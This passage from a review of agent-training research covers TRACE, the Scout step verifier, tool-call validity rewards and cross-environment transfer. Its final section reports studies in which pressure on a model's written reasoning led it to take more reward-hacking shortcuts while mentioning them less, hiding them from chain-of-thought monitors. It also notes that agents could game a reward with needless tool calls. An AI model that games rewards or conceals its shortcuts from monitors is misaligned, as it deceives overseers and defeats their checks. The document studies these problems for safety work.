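Suppose the sales agent makes 200 runs, of which 120 fail and 80 succeed. Comparing the rows received with the rows matched is marked as necessary in 90 of the failed runs, and the agent skips it in 36 of those (40%). It is also marked as necessary in 50 of the successful runs, and the agent skips it in 5 of those (10%). The gap is 30 points, and the 36 runs are 30% of all 120 failures, so TRACE keeps the capability. The table also includes two capabilities that TRACE would reject.

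| Capability | Lacking in failed runs | Lacking in successful runs | Gap | Share of all failures | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing row counts | 36 of 90 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 30 points | 30% | Yes |
| Saving the report in the right format | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 65 points | 7.5% | No, too rare |
| Stating the date range in the report | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 10 points | 50% | No, gap too small |

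Comparing failed runs with successful ones is a strength that many failure studies lack, but the numbers depend on the labeling model. By Kang and colleagues' definition, an agent cannot succeed at a task without a capability that the task requires, so a "lacking" label on a successful run means that the model mislabeled the run or that the task didn't need the capability. If the model's input reveals which runs failed, hindsight could also widen the gap between failed and successful runs, as seems to have happened in the debates that Pitre and colleagues labeled.

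TRACE's selection was at least stable. In ten repeated analyses, it chose the same three capabilities every time and a fourth in eight.

### How much TRACE improved the agents

Kang and colleagues tested TRACE mainly on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B solved.

| Method | What it uses | τ²-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
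|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| ADP | Public records of other agents' runs | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| AWM | General-purpose practice environments | 38.4% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on the benchmark | The benchmark's own tasks | 37.8% | – |
| SWE-RL | Reinforcement learning for software repair | – | 32.6% |
| GEPA | Descriptions of TRACE's capabilities, added to the prompt | 39.6% | 31.0% |
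| One TRACE adapter | Practice tasks for one capability | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Full TRACE | Practice tasks for several capabilities | 48.2% | 41.0% |

The full TRACE system improved on the untrained model by 15.3 points on τ²-Bench and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. The other methods had matching training budgets. On τ²-Bench, TRACE reached its final score after 5,120 practice runs, but it overtook GEPA and reinforcement learning in less than a quarter as many. Reinforcement learning was unstable, and its score fell to 35.4% after 3,840 runs before ending at 37.8%.

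The improvement on τ²-Bench held when Kang and colleagues allowed some randomness in the model's choices and ran each test three times, with average success rising from 32.1% to 46.1%. The gains were smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which improved from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-Bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

The SWE-bench result is better evidence than the τ²-Bench result that the diagnosis helps with new tasks, because the researchers identified the missing capabilities on a separate collection of software problems. For τ²-Bench, they used failed runs on the benchmark itself.

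### Did the diagnosis cause the gain?

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the specific capabilities the agent lacked. Their closest test of this compares one TRACE adapter with AWM, whose practice environments are unrelated to the agent's failures. On τ²-Bench, the adapter solved three more tasks than AWM out of 164.

Even that small difference may not be due to the diagnosis. TRACE's practice tasks copy the benchmark's tools and data formats, while AWM's environments do not, so an agent might benefit from practicing with the benchmark's tools regardless of what the tasks teach.

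Nearly half of TRACE's total improvement on τ²-Bench came from using separate adapters with a gate. A single adapter trained on a mixture of all the practice tasks scored 40.9%, 8.0 points above the untrained model, and separate adapters with a gate added another 7.3 points. None of the methods based on untargeted data used separate adapters with a gate, which might have helped them too.

The paper has no experiment that replaces the diagnosed capabilities with random ones, or with practice tasks grouped by subject, such as cancellations and exchanges. A direct test would use three sets of practice tasks built with the benchmark's tools: one for capabilities the agent lacks, one for capabilities it already has, and one for the types of job it fails most often. Each set would get the same number of runs, adapters and gates. If all three led to similar scores, the diagnosis would have contributed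 little.

The GEPA result suggests that practice works better than instructions. GEPA started from the same capabilities and refined their descriptions to improve the agent's success rate, but it reached only 39.6% on τ²-Bench.

### Are the capabilities reasoning errors?

TRACE identified four missing capabilities on τ²-Bench and two on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use on a simulated phone.

| Missing capability | Example | Closest type of failure |
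|---|---|---|
| Structured data reasoning | Misreads which of several prices is for economy class | Reasoning error |
| Tool-calling precision | Refunds a gift card although the order shows a credit card | Wrong action, possibly from a misreading |
| Multi-step task completion | Cancels one of two reservations, skips the other changes and says goodbye | Often a reasoning error: treats part of the job as all of it |
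| Precondition verification | Cancels a ticket without checking whether the airline's policy allows it | Skipped step |
| Permission error recovery | Gives up when low-battery mode blocks the wifi, instead of turning that mode off | Missing skill |
| Date and time reasoning | Guesses today's date from a raw timestamp instead of converting it with a tool | Reasoning error |

Some of the capabilities on the list correspond to bad inferences, but the definition refers only to actions, so TRACE can be applied without knowing what the agent believed. An agent that skips a policy check because it thinks the ticket qualifies gets the same practice as one that never considers the policy.

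The categories are also broad. Structured data reasoning could include the sales agent's misreading of the row count, but also choosing the wrong price or mixing up two products. Practice tasks in searching and filtering records might never include a partial result, and then the training would miss the row-count error.

### Scout, a verifier trained on the location of mistakes

A model can also learn from labels that don't name the type of error. Rahman and colleagues used step labels like those in TRAVERSE to train Scout, a small, 4-billion-parameter verifier that reads an agent's run and marks each step as correct or incorrect.

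The human labels came without reasons, so the researchers showed them to Gemini 3 Flash and had it write an explanation for every verdict. They kept an explanation only if its verdicts matched the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate 1,904 of these explanations, then had it write its own and rewarded it for matching the labels.

The reward had to prevent an easy trick. Most steps are correct, so a verifier that approves everything is usually right. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that it recognizes and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it catches. Approving everything gives R_c = 1 and R_i = 0, which would still average 0.5. Rahman and colleagues multiply the two instead. For a failed run, the reward is

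r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × v,

where v is 1 if the verifier's verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose a failed run has 25 correct steps and 5 incorrect ones. A verifier that recognizes 24 of the correct steps, catches 2 of the mistakes and concludes that the run failed earns 0.7 × 0.96 × 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.57. One that approves everything earns nothing.

Scout can improve an agent's results without changing the agent. The agent attempts a task several times, and Scout picks the attempt it rates most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model than Scout, reached only 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts.

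The gains were smaller elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, success rose from 75.6% to 78.0%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% in a single attempt. On BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks unlike anything in Scout's training, success rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

These gains required no error categories, so a developer who only needs to choose between attempts may not need a taxonomy. But Gemini's explanations probably described many reasoning errors in plain language, and Scout may have learned from them. Researchers could test whether the labels for individual steps were necessary by training a second verifier only on whether each run passed.

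Selection also has drawbacks. The agent has to make several attempts at every task (five on Terminal-Bench) and does not learn from its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a verifier like Scout to score steps while an agent trains, but they haven't tested this. A biased verifier could reinforce the wrong steps. When GPT-5.5 judged software-repair runs in their benchmark, about two in five of the runs it flagged as failed were correct.

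### Rewarding tool calls that work

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for making tool calls that execute. The software already records whether a call executes, so this alternative to reasoning labels needs no annotation.

They argue that a failed command keeps doing harm because the command and its error message stay in the text the agent reads before each later decision. To test this in ALFWorld, they paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, keeping the household and the number of actions left the same. Success fell by 4.3 to 8.8 points, compared with 0.9 to 5.9 points when they inserted neutral text of the same length. In matched comparisons, the failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did, so their content did some harm beyond making the record longer.

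For training, the researchers calculate

R = tool calls that executed / all tool calls.

They compare each run's R and task success separately with those of other attempts at the same task, then combine the two comparisons. If every attempt at a task fails, success alone gives the agent nothing to learn from, but R can still favor the attempts with fewer broken commands.

This beat training on success alone in all six combinations of model and environment, by 3.3 to 10.0 percentage points. With the model Qwen3-8B, success rose from 31.2% to 41.2% in ALFWorld and from 55.1% to 58.4% on math problems that the agent could use code to solve. The gain also depended on how the signal entered training, since the ALFWorld agent reached only 33.6% when the researchers simply added R to the reward.

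However, the largest gain may partly reflect a weak baseline. Training on success alone left the ALFWorld agent slightly worse than the untrained model, which solved 31.4% of tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, raised a similar-sized model from 26.6% to 92.0% in the same environment by rewarding success alone. The two studies used different models and settings, but the extra signal might have helped less if the success-only training had been better tuned.

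The signal also can't detect an error like the sales agent's. Every query in that run executed, so the agent would get a perfect R for a report that was wrong by $6.6 million. An agent might also raise R by adding unnecessary calls. If four of its five calls work and it adds five unnecessary ones that also work, R rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The reward still includes task success, which limits this, but Wang and colleagues found that giving R too much weight could lower accuracy.

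A developer whose agent keeps issuing malformed commands can first use tool-call validity, a simpler signal than reasoning labels, to choose training data. But it offers little help with the silent failures that reasoning labels are supposed to catch.

### Does the training carry over to other environments?

If training corrects a general reasoning error, the agent should also improve in environments it was not trained in. Xi and colleagues trained models in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. They did not choose the training tasks by diagnosing failures, so their results show how well ordinary reinforcement learning transfers to new environments. The table gives the changes in score for the larger of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B.

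| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving objects in a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. A large improvement on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has lost a general bad habit.

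Some skills did carry over. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In one example from the study, the untrained agent pasted the shopper's entire request into the search bar, while the trained agent searched for the key details. A taxonomy based on tasks would record this weakness separately for shopping and question answering, even though the same training helped with both.

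Training can also create new weaknesses. The agent's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it was trained on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. Practice tasks that always display the row count prominently might similarly teach the sales agent to use the count only when a tool displays it that way.

TRACE's improvements on τ²-Bench partly carried over to ToolSandbox. After TRACE training for τ²-Bench, the agent's average ToolSandbox score rose from 0.411 to 0.482 out of 1, compared with 0.430 after ordinary reinforcement learning on τ²-Bench. Training for ToolSandbox itself raised the score to 0.552. The number of perfectly completed tasks rose only from 19 to 20 of 129 after training for τ²-Bench, but reached 26 after training for ToolSandbox.

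Xi and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. In WebShop, agents trained there lost track of earlier information in 4.3% of their failures, compared with 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. A developer who moves an agent to a new environment should therefore not expect the same mix of errors.

Confirmation bias, which here includes failing to verify an answer, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting. The researchers take this as a sign that trained agents are overconfident. However, they only compared trained agents in familiar and unfamiliar environments, so the figures do not show whether training made the problem worse.

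Guessing or making up answers accounted for 23.8% of SearchQA failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among those that were not. These percentages need adjusting for how often the agents failed. If we apply the larger model's success rates, the agent trained in SearchQA would have guessed in about 13% of all attempts and the others in about 15%. This rough estimate suggests that practicing with the search tool made the agent more successful but hardly reduced its guessing.

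### When training changes the written reasoning

Developers could also penalize an agent whenever its written reasoning contains the labeled error. In the sales run, a monitoring model could look for sentences like "I have every order". A 2025 OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, gives some reason to try this. It found that GPT-4o could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and that this could work far better than looking only at actions and outputs. Adding such a monitor to the reward also produced more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as they were optimized only lightly.

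The agent may stop writing the sentence but keep making the mistake. Google observed something similar with shortcuts, which let a model score well without properly doing the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes, describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions were 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

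A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If the total rose in line with the signs in the solutions, the model would take 126 at the end and not mention about 46. The number it mentioned would fall from 89 to about 80. Counting only those would suggest a modest improvement, and searching for suspicious words would suggest a large one, although the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

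The run was small and was not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic has accidentally put similar pressure on written reasoning more than once. The post argues that such incidents can make deliberate misbehavior look unintentional, because the written reasoning no longer reveals the intent. Annotators using a failure taxonomy could therefore label a deliberate shortcut as an honest reasoning error. The post also warns that later models could inherit the problem if developers start their training with the affected models' reasoning.

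Honest mistakes may respond to training differently from shortcuts, since an agent that misreads a row count isn't hiding anything. But penalizing the sentence that states the misreading would have the same weakness, because the agent could avoid the penalty by writing less. If it stopped mentioning the rows but still reported $2.1 million, annotators would find fewer stated misreadings, and the error would seem to have gone away.

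Rewarding something the agent has to do is safer. In a practice task with partial results, a program can check whether the agent fetched all 4,212 rows and reported the right total, whatever it wrote along the way. TRACE scores its practice tasks this way, by checking tool calls, database changes and final answers. Scout judges the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, so using it to score training would risk hiding errors.
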